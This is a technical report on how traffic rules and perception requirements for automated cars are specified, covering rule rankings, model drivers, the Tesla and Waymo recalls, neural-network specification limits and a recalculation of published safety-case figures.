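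One remedy is to leave some cases undecided. The German original requires drivers to keep their distance "generally", which allows for exceptions such as moving off after waiting in traffic. The workshop paper gives two versions of the rule, one that identifies definite compliance and one that identifies definite violations. A violation is definite only if, among other conditions, the vehicles are not part of a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. Software can decide the definite cases and pass the rest to a person. That works well for reviewing recorded drives, but a moving car can't wait for a person to decide.

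So far researchers have mostly used these formulas to check driving rather than produce it. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated theirs on recorded data from more than 2,500 vehicles. Later, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covered junctions with lights, signs or neither. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. A 2025 survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, shows that the field has grown since, but it is still a field of research.

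A formula of this type also gives only a yes or a no, so driving 1 km/h over the limit counts the same as driving 50 km/h over. Some researchers instead use signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a car keeps or breaks a rule. A car needs that information whenever it can't keep all the rules at once.

### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) start from that situation in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, an automated-car developer owned by the supplier Aptiv. They write that the company's cars used the method, but say in a footnote that the published examples are simplified.

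In a rulebook, a rule is a score for how badly a possible course of events violates something, with zero for full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could score 0 if the car obeys the limit and 1 if it doesn't, but then a car that has to exceed the limit briefly can't improve its score by slowing down again. A better score is the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. One suggested score for collisions with people is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash will still brake as hard as it can.

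The engineers then rank the rules. One of the paper's examples has an obstacle in the lane and four possible paths, which score as follows.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the boundary and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: the same, by a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 |

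Suppose "don't get blocked" ranks highest, which makes path A the worst. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of obstacles, the car takes path B, and if that order is reversed, it takes C. Path D is worse than C on length, the lowest-ranked rule. The engineers can also leave the two middle rules unranked relative to each other, in which case B and C both comply and the developers of the planning software may choose between them. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a national rulebook could set the important priorities and leave the rest to local rules or individual manufacturers.

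Under strict ranking, however, a higher rule always wins, even when breaking it slightly would prevent a serious violation of a lower one. In another of the paper's examples, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that somebody else caused, so the car hits the obstacle, which sounds reasonable. But suppose a pedestrian runs into the road against a red light, and the car can avoid them only by scraping a parked van. The scrape would be the car's fault and the pedestrian's injury would not, so under strict ranking the car hits the pedestrian. Engineers can avoid this by ranking harm to people above fault, or by giving two rules the same rank and adding up their scores with weights. Somebody then has to choose the weights, and so decide how much damage to a van is equivalent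 to an injury.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines ranked rules with the logic described above, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to situations with uncertain outcomes.

### Matching a model driver

A regulator can also describe a driver instead of writing rules, and require the car to do at least as well as that driver. UN Regulation 157 does this for events such as another vehicle cutting in, where the car must avoid any crash that the regulation's model driver could have avoided. This driver notices the cut-in once the other vehicle is 37.5 cm off the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

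With a closing speed of 60 km/h, the model driver needs about 42 metres and uses 19 of them before the brakes begin to work. When the UN extended the regulation to higher speeds, it added a second model, whose driver begins slowing gently before the situation becomes critical. This is closer to what a careful person does, because someone who sees a car drifting towards their lane usually lifts off the accelerator well before they need to brake hard.

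Waymo has its own model driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This makes the model better than the drivers in many real crashes, who were impaired or looking elsewhere. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described a simulated reference agent whose response times, steering and braking came from recordings of people driving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo uses the model as an acceptance criterion, by comparing how often its system and the model collide in the same scenarios and how often those collisions injure someone.

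NIEON's response time rises linearly with the time the conflict takes to become obvious, because people react faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts. Waymo can make the model stricter by shortening every response time by the same amount, which is roughly like picking a better driver from the population. Shortening them by 0.3 seconds makes the model brake 4.2 metres earlier at 50 km/h. This adjustment plays the same role as b₁ in RSS, and here Waymo, the company that has to pass the test, sets the value. Waymo bases its choice on the minimum needed for the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that also needs interpretation.

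In 2022, Waymo published simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona. The NIEON model prevented 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's system prevented 75%. The system also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. The model is a demanding standard, and enough of it is public for others to dispute it.

But the test covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and it counts only collisions and injuries, so it can't detect a car that drives badly without hitting anyone. The model also doesn't specify whether a car may cross a solid line, so a maker needs another source for that rule.

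### Crossing a solid line

Safe driving sometimes requires breaking a rule. In the simplest of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle and can only get around it by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding the collision ranks above respecting the line, so the car crosses. The example assumes that nobody is coming the other way, and few people would object to crossing in that case.

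A real car has to check that the oncoming lane is clear before it pulls out to pass the obstacle. Suppose it passes at 20 km/h and spends 30 metres on the wrong side of the road. That takes 5.4 seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres. The passing car therefore needs to see at least 105 metres of clear road, plus any safety margin. Allowing a car to break the rule thus adds a perception requirement, and a car that can't meet it should stay where it is.

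A parked delivery van is a harder case than an emergency. Nobody is in danger if the car waits, but it may have to wait for twenty minutes with a queue behind it. Legislators have sometimes made an exception for this. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Engineers can write that exception directly into the specification. Where the law has no such exception, somebody has to decide whether the car should break the law or block the road.

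Censi and colleagues want national regulations to set the priorities after a public debate, leaving developers to decide only what the regulations don't cover. Regulators have barely begun to do this. The EU requirement to give human life the highest priority is a kind of ranking, but it doesn't settle what a car should do about a parked van. For now the maker usually decides, though sometimes a remote assistant does, and in one case the driver chooses through a settings menu.

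It seems reasonable to let a manufacturer plan for a vehicle to break a rule when this protects someone, as long as the manufacturer writes the exception down and shows it to the authority. Saving time is a much weaker reason, and if an exception for convenience is worth having, legislators can grant it to everybody.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla granted itself one. In October 2020 it gave some users of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system, a function called "rolling stop". At junctions where every road has a stop sign, the car could drive through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. Tesla's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

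- the driver had enabled the function in the settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

This is a rather good specification, because a test engineer could check everything in it except "relevant" and "sufficient". Judging by the filing, the software did what Tesla intended, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. But American traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, even at an empty junction. Many human drivers ignore this rule, so a system that copied them would too, and one could even defend the function as natural driving.

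Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to a recall that switched the function off in 53,822 cars. The filing attributes the defect to the design itself, so testing the cars against their specification would not have revealed it. Finding it required comparing the specification with the law. American regulators don't approve cars before sale, so about 15 months passed before the recall.

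Swerving across the solid line prevents a crash, whereas rolling through the stop sign saves a few seconds. Written into a rulebook, Tesla's function would rank smooth progress above obeying a stop sign. Letting drivers choose this in a settings menu doesn't help, since they have no authority to waive the rule either.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and gives the details in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

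Waymo's December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the car's behaviour to its handling of priority vehicles rather than a failure to recognise the bus. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

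A car should stay stopped for a school bus that is loading, and it should not obstruct buses. The specification needed to set which requirement took priority, and the software had them in the wrong order. According to the filing, the remedy stopped the software from ranking "don't impede" above "remain stationary" for a school bus with active signals. Waymo doesn't describe its software as a rulebook, but a written ranking would have made this kind of fault easier to spot.

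The wrong order had also been harmless for some time. The feature for priority vehicles was older, but the cars began to behave this way only when a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions made the car more likely to appear to be in the way. Engineers who reviewed only that change would have checked the predictions and not the rules for responding to them, which contained the wrong order.

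Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. The release named in the filing as the cause probably doesn't explain every case, because the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six incidents with the city's school buses since May, three months before that release. Videos of the six show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line to pass the bus at least three times, which is also a violation.

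The incidents continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

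In this case, the car behaved correctly until a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. If the account is accurate, the flaw is in the procedure that let one mistaken answer release the car. A stricter requirement would keep the car stopped for as long as its cameras showed a stop arm, whatever the assistant replied. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which illustrates why ordinary drivers would be a poor reference model for this situation. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That comparison may help estimate the risk, but the law requires every driver to stop.

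The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

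## What can be required of a learned component

A rule such as "stay stopped for a school bus" works only if the car recognises school buses. Neural networks do most of this recognition, and it is harder to write requirements for a network than for a brake or a camera. The pedestrian example required the network to find at least 99% of pedestrians 40 pixels tall or more, but it never defined "pedestrian", so nobody can count how many the network found or missed.

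### Examples in place of a specification

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify what a component does before they build it, refining each requirement into more detailed ones. In the 2012 paper *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch argued that this assumption fails for software that interprets a car's surroundings.

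An airbag, by comparison, must open in an accident. Its designers translate "accident" into a certain acceleration, and the translation is imperfect. In one German court case, a pothole had caused the same acceleration and set off the airbag. But the designers know the rule in advance, so they can study where it fails, and the rule covers every possible sensor reading.

Object recognition has no such rule. Engineers have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving labeled with the right answers, and these specify nothing about images outside the set. The engineers pick a general-purpose model and adjust its parameters until it does well on the samples. The software requirements then describe a learning program that could be used for almost anything, although the safety goal above them concerns this car and its hazards. Testing has the same gap, because an engineer can show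 that every untrained neuron in a network computes its function correctly without producing any evidence that the car will brake for the right things.

Spanfelner and colleagues wrote about how radar detects vehicles, drinks cans and gully covers. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) extended the argument to pedestrians by asking what the specification for recognising one would be. They suggested that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture human categories and people also need examples to learn them.

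*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates what share of ISO 26262's methods for verifying and testing software can still be used on a learned component, giving double weight to the methods the standard highly recommends. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods remain usable. Neural networks also can't be read like program code. That drawback alone leaves 97% of the testing methods usable but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walk-throughs. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems.

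Spanfelner and colleagues proposed an approach much like that of the later ISO 21448, rather than concluding that such systems are unacceptable. It involved testing the conditions that cause sensor errors and accepting a certain rate of dangerous errors. For a radar that mistakes cans for cars, they also considered making the brakes respond only to moving objects. This has its own dangers, since the vehicle may not brake for a stopped car. Ford later did something similar with BlueCruise at motorway speeds.

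### Partial specifications

Salay and colleagues accept that nobody can fully specify a pedestrian detector's behaviour, but they argue that engineers can still specify a good deal. The requirement "Identify pedestrians" is abstract but complete, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. They can also write careful requirements for the data. Salay and colleagues concede that completeness "is still an issue" for these data requirements and propose coverage as a substitute, much as software testers check that their test cases cover the important kinds of input.

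Engineers can also write a *partial specification*, a set of statements that hold for every input without settling every case. Salay and Czarnecki give several examples for pedestrians:

| Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall |
| Sufficient condition | Anything standing that has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is a pedestrian |
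| Invariant | Moving the person within the image, or adding snow, does not change the answer |
| Context | A pedestrian is not in a shop window, since that may be a mannequin |

Each statement covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do. Engineers can use the statements to choose data, guide training, and check the network's output while the car is driving.

But a rule about legs needs software that recognises legs, and "leg" is no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame, although software that does this still learns partly from examples. The height limit is more practical because a lidar can measure height, but the figure is evidently a matter of judgement, since the 2017 paper put it at 9 feet and the 2018 paper at 8.

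Another option is to avoid specifying what a pedestrian is. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" covers pedestrians too, and Salay and Czarnecki believe that engineers could specify it fully and implement it with suitable sensors and ordinary programming. They would require ordinary programming wherever it is good enough. Such an obstacle detector is a useful backup, but "obstacle" is harder to define than they suggest. A gully cover is not an obstacle, though a radar may report it as one, and few people would want a car to brake hard on a motorway for a plastic bag. The car also has to know which obstacles are people in order to predict what they will do.

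### A wheelchair, a costume and a poster

A person in a wheelchair is under 8 feet tall, so the necessary condition doesn't rule them out. But they aren't standing, so the sufficient condition doesn't include them, which leaves the classification to the network. This is fairly easy to fix by specifying that wheelchair users count as pedestrians and requiring enough of them in the training and test images. The reply to Spanfelner and colleagues works well here, as long as somebody thinks of wheelchairs, and then of mobility scooters and people lying in the road.

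Someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume clearly still meets the definition of a person. But no list of costumes will be complete, and the height check will reject a correct detection if the costume is taller than 8 feet. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) reached a similar limit in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They wanted to specify which changes to an image a detector must tolerate, but left changes of clothing to future work because they could not express them as a formal transformation. The requirement to detect obstacles gives the best protection here, since the car should stop for anything that size in its path.

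A life-size poster of a standing woman has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so it meets the sufficient condition for a pedestrian without being one. In one design that Salay and Czarnecki describe, programmed rules examine each input first and the network receives only what the rules can't settle. The network therefore couldn't correct this mistake, and the car might brake for the poster. Engineers could add the condition that a pedestrian is not flat, which requires a measurement of depth. The shop-window rule requires one too, because a real person in front of the window appears inside its outline in a camera image.

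Spanfelner and colleagues therefore seem right that rules alone won't be enough to recognize a pedestrian in an image. The poster also shows that a plausible rule can be wrong. Partial specifications are still worth writing, partly because writing them brings up cases such as wheelchairs before the car encounters one. But it would be safer for a failed check to make the car more cautious than to delete a detection.

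### Forms a requirement can take

Requirements on a learned component mostly take one of four forms. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Form | Example for a pedestrian detector | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance figure | Find at least 99% of pedestrians 40 pixels tall or more | Whether the missed 1% were in front of the car |
| Robustness to a named change | Give the same result when the image is up to 30% darker | Any change that nobody named |
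| Property of the output | Never lose a visible pedestrian for more than two images in a row | A mistake that stays the same from image to image |
| Parity with human perception | Find every pedestrian that people can find in the same image | People whom a human driver could not see either |

Performance figures are the most familiar form of requirement. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), discusses a proposal to make these figures more cautious by allowing for sample size, among other things. If a network finds 99 out of 100 pedestrians, its true recall could easily be 96%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 99%, engineers would need a test with 299 independent pedestrians and no misses. A requirement that gives only the percentage leaves the sample size to whoever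 runs the test.

Hu and colleagues say that a complete robustness requirement defines an exact change to the image, the range over which the change applies, and what should happen to each output. For example, if engineers shift a pedestrian 50 pixels to the right, the box that the detector draws should also move 50 pixels to the right, while its size and the label "pedestrian" stay the same. If they add slight noise, no output should change, so the detector should lose no objects and report no new ones.

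Output properties can concern size, position or consistency over time. The height limit is one example. Another would be a requirement to keep an object's movement history when its label changes. Uber's software in Tempe discarded this history each time it reclassified Elaine Herzberg. Engineers can check this property without defining a pedestrian, and requiring it would have addressed a fault that recall doesn't measure. They still have to justify the limits they set. In the table, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres while a pedestrian goes undetected for two images at ten images a second.

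### If a person can see it

A robustness requirement needs to specify the range of image changes a detector should tolerate, but a limit such as "up to 30% darker" is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues propose basing the range on human vision, so that the detector should still recognise an object after any change that doesn't stop people from recognising it.

Their 2020 position paper used no human participants, relying instead on a formula that estimates whether people would notice a distortion. For one street photograph, the formula classified random noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. The researchers added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran YOLO v4, a widely used object detector. It now mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Finding the car was an improvement, but it broke the requirement to report no new objects.

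The formula's limit looks doubtful. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual in image software, a variance of 0.067 means a typical pixel changes by about a quarter of the full range, which most people would surely notice. The noise in the test was much fainter, at around 3% of the range, so the detector's mistake still counts against it. But the example suggests that the limit should be set by asking people what they notice rather than by using a formula.

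In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed photographs to about 2,000 people recruited online, for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether they showed a car. They altered the photographs in eight ways: brightness, contrast, two kinds of colour change, blur, frost, noise and JPEG compression. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 80,000 answers, half of them for unaltered photographs.

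The researchers then measured each alteration on a scale from 0, for no visible harm, to 1, for a complete loss of visual information. For each type, they looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and repeated four of the alterations with CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny and blurred.

| Alteration | Limit for ImageNet | Limit for CIFAR-10 |
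|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerated a great deal, but the limits depend on the images. A carmaker can't take them from the paper and would have to repeat the experiment for its own cameras, roads and objects. This may be practical, since participants spent far less time on the images than people spend labelling a training set, according to the paper.

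Within these limits, the network can be required to be as accurate on altered images as on the originals. A separate requirement, with its own limits, is that it give the same answers on both, right or wrong. Engineers can check this second requirement without labelling any images. A network can meet either requirement and still perform poorly. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network is right about one image in three both before and after a change in brightness, and so meets the accuracy requirement. A requirement for equal accuracy therefore has to come with a performance figure.

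None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was nearly impossible to pass. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy versions. Given the measured statistical spread, it would have had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, but its score on the originals was already less than half a point below 100%. The burden of proof was also different for networks, which were considered affected by the noise until the data ruled out a significant drop, while people were considered unaffected until the data showed one.

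The size of the drop is more informative. The six networks tested on ImageNet lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the alteration, while the seven tested on CIFAR-10 lost between 0.8 and 8. Even a loss of less than half a percentage point can matter, since it nearly doubled ResNet50's error rate, from 0.47% to 0.92%. The failures did not surprise the researchers, since nobody had trained the networks on images covering the whole range.

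Parity is attractive because it replaces an arbitrary range with one that engineers can measure and defend. So far the evidence covers only cars in still photographs. Hu and colleagues left object detection, which a car needs to locate pedestrians, to future experiments. Parity should be a minimum, because a car with lidar should be able to detect someone in dark clothes on an unlit road whom a driver may not see.

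### What the guidance asks for

Habibullah and colleagues found that practitioners have trouble specifying perception in advance and often fall back on scenarios and ODDs. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), written for a joint research body of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, is the most concrete of several guidelines meant to help. It covers learned components for perception and planning at Level 2 and above, and lists what carmakers and suppliers should tell each other.

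The carmaker provides the intended function, the ODD and the performance targets. The supplier describes the sensors, the assumptions about what objects look like, the training and the test results. The supplier should also measure how glare, darkness, rain and similar disturbances affect the output, and state what happens when dust is on the lens. If the component does nothing about the dust, the supplier has to disclose that. The guideline also recommends examples likely to fool a classifier, including air-filled plastic bags and "banners with human pictures", so a supplier who follows it should have tested the component on the poster.

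Its sample specification for a vehicle detector is less convincing. The detector must find stationary and moving cars and trucks up to 100 metres away "under all weather conditions", in light as faint as 0.1 lux and at ten images a second. Motion blur must stay below 20 pixels. The sample gives no figure for how many vehicles the detector may miss, and "all weather" is the kind of phrase that an ODD should replace. Under the guideline, developers should also set target values for measures such as recall and explain how they derived them, but it contains no method for doing so. Li and colleagues call the guideline deliberately lightweight because the field is immature.

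They also allowed for the safety standards ISO was then preparing. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. Developers have to derive safety requirements for such a component from those of the system around it, and then argue with evidence that it meets them. The document sets out a process and doesn't prescribe what share of pedestrians a component must detect.

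The University of York has two methods for the same task. SACE, which has eight stages, starts with the whole autonomous system and its surroundings and works down to safety requirements for each component. For learned components, developers then follow the six stages of AMLAS to derive requirements on the model and its data from those safety requirements, and to build a safety case. Several projects have applied AMLAS.

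Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that neither method gives detailed guidance on writing a clear safety requirement for a learned component, judging whether it is good enough, or demonstrating its link to the requirement above it. Hawkins is an author of both methods, which makes the criticism more credible. The survey found few concrete solutions elsewhere. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of robustness, and nobody has established how much partial specification is enough.

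The survey suggests attaching a *satisfaction argument* to each link, a written reason why the lower requirements are enough to meet the higher one. For the pedestrian detector, someone would have to explain why keeping the car from hitting people requires 99% recall rather than 97% or 99.9%. Researchers have derived a requirement this way for lane centring, where a camera's error translates fairly directly into an error in the car's position on the road.

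## Deriving perception requirements from a vehicle requirement

To justify a figure such as 99% recall, engineers have to derive a score for a neural network from a failure rate for the whole car. The most detailed public attempt is *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a University of York study of lane centring that traces a single vehicle requirement down to the model. Its chain of requirements is worth copying, but recalculating several of its figures gives different results.

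### Keeping a car in its lane

The car in the study is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 m/s (112 km/h) on an American highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. When it is centred, it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

| Level | Requirement |
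|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Do not rely on markings from earlier images for more than 0.94 s |
| Learned component | Keep within limits for position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs without a detection |
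| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and an average squared position error below "0.66 m" |

The tracker can bridge a short gap by extending the markings it detected earlier, so one bad image does little harm, but a mistake that lasts is dangerous. The study treats 0.94 seconds as 94 images, which implies 100 images a second. At that rate, 143 images last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

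A conventional requirement would have the detector report the lane positions whenever the markings are visible, with no allowance for a component that is right only most of the time. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore use a fixed form with eight fields: the context, the condition, the quantity measured, the relation (such as "below"), the limit, the number of images it applies to, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence. A completed form might read: "In dry daylight, when both markings are visible, the sideways error shall not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95% confidence." The failure probability and confidence figures here are invented, and the study leaves the confidence field for later work.

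### Recalculating the figures

Shahbeigi and colleagues also leave their full derivations for a later paper. They publish enough to reconstruct much of the arithmetic, and the reconstruction below is this report's own.

One of their limits is that the network may report no marking in at most 79.8% of images. This figure follows from

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability that the study allows for a run of failures. A network could thus come up empty in four images out of five and still pass. Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that each image is an independent trial, like the toss of a coin. But the car moves only 31 centimetres between images, so the glare or worn paint that hid a marking in one image will probably hide it in the next. Suppose that a network that has missed a marking misses it again in the next image with 95% probability. About one miss in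 120 then lasts for 94 images. With just one new miss an hour, the car would exceed the limit every 120 hours or so.

The calculation also treats a probability per set of images as a rate per hour. Even if the images were independent, 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ would be the probability for one particular set of 94 images, and an hour has about 360,000 places where a run could start. The expected rate is therefore roughly 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ runs per hour, over 4,000 times the vehicle's whole budget, although not every run would take the car out of its lane. Correcting this only lowers the limit from 0.798 to about 0.73, because a small reduction in the limit greatly reduces its 94th power. The limit depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

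The study does try to allow for errors that follow one another. It starts with a probability p of an error in the first image and lets this probability grow by 5% with each further image. Multiplying all 143 probabilities gives

p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 142) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≈ 0.027.

But a probability cannot keep growing by 5% per image for 143 images. The calculated value passes 1 after about 75 images and reaches 27 by the last. If the probability is capped at 1, the permitted p rises to about 0.24, so the published limit is stricter than the study's own model requires. This does not justify relaxing the limit, because the study gives no measurement to support the 5% growth rate. With 10% growth per image, the same formula would give a limit of 0.001.

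An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the study requires only 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the stricter value against other safeguards in the design and against validation results, but they give no figures for either. The study also derives its recall threshold of 0.910 from a limit of 2.7% for all errors, yet if markings are visible in nearly every image, that recall allows the network to miss them in about 9% of images.

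The last model requirement limits the average squared error to 0.66 m, but squared errors are measured in square metres. Reading the limit as 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the perception requirement permits. Squaring 0.66 m gives a limit of 0.44 m², but an average is still the wrong measure, because nine perfect detections and one that is two metres off would average 0.4 m² and pass.

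So an engineer should not copy the numbers. The chain of links is still valuable, and anyone can find the mistakes above because Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote the links down. The form of the requirements is valuable too, because whoever writes one has to state a number of images and a permitted probability. Shahbeigi and colleagues also rightly distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If a particular input always makes the network fail, they want engineers to remove the fault rather than assign it a probability, and to repeat the safety process whenever validation exposes such a fault.

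Engineers also attach each model requirement to a part of the ODD. They might begin with sunshine, then add rain, and continue until the parts cover everything in the ODD that affects the network. They record the attributes they leave out, such as air temperature, so that somebody can challenge the omission later.

### Twelve images of one sign

A smaller example from aviation shows the problem with independence more clearly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The component processes 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects the sign in at least six of them.

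If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is well within the objective, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image.

Now suppose that one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, and that the network never misses any other sign. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the component overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

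Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He says engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements but not when they verify them, so they have to test the component on realistic sequences. Such tests should reveal the problem with faded signs. But he also argues that a component that meets the derived requirements will meet the safety objective by construction. The faded signs are a counterexample unless engineers also test the requirement on whole sequences. The 10% figure is best treated as a target for the model's developers, and the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the actual requirement.

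Correlation also increases the number of signs needed for testing. Pai calculates that checking the miss rate closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent samples. Twelve images of one sign are not 12 independent samples, so the test would need closer to 26,393 different signs than to a twelfth of that, about 2,200.

### From a crash rate to a single image

Engineers also have to connect a miss rate to the number of crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that published safety cases lacked this connection. In one template, a claim near the top limits the number of crashes per million miles, and a claim near the bottom is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. No claim in between connects the misses in the other 13% to the number of crashes.

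Their linking argument supplies it with a multiplication. Engineers list the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash, and for each one they work out which sequences of errors would be dangerous. The risk is then

how often the situation occurs × how likely a dangerous sequence is × how likely that sequence is to end in a crash.

In the paper's example, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking, beginning 19.65 metres from the stopped car, is enough to cause a crash. The lidar detector produces ten results a second, so the interruption corresponds to five results. The system also keeps tracking a car through nine missed detections, so it takes at least 14 misses to cause a crash.

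They then tested the detector only on recordings with a car ahead, and counted only failures to detect that car.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses during one approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives a crash probability of about 10⁻⁴ per approach to a stopped car. With a stopped car every 500 metres and 1.1 metres travelled per frame, the final result is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or one crash every 5,000 kilometres.

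That is an upper limit based on cautious assumptions, and no maker could accept it as it stands. Almost 90% of the risk comes from crowded scenes, which make up about 4% of all scenes. The detector did slightly better in those scenes than in ordinary ones, but the test included only 67 frames of them, so the margin of error is very wide. The team could therefore lower the limit considerably by testing more crowded scenes, without changing the detector.

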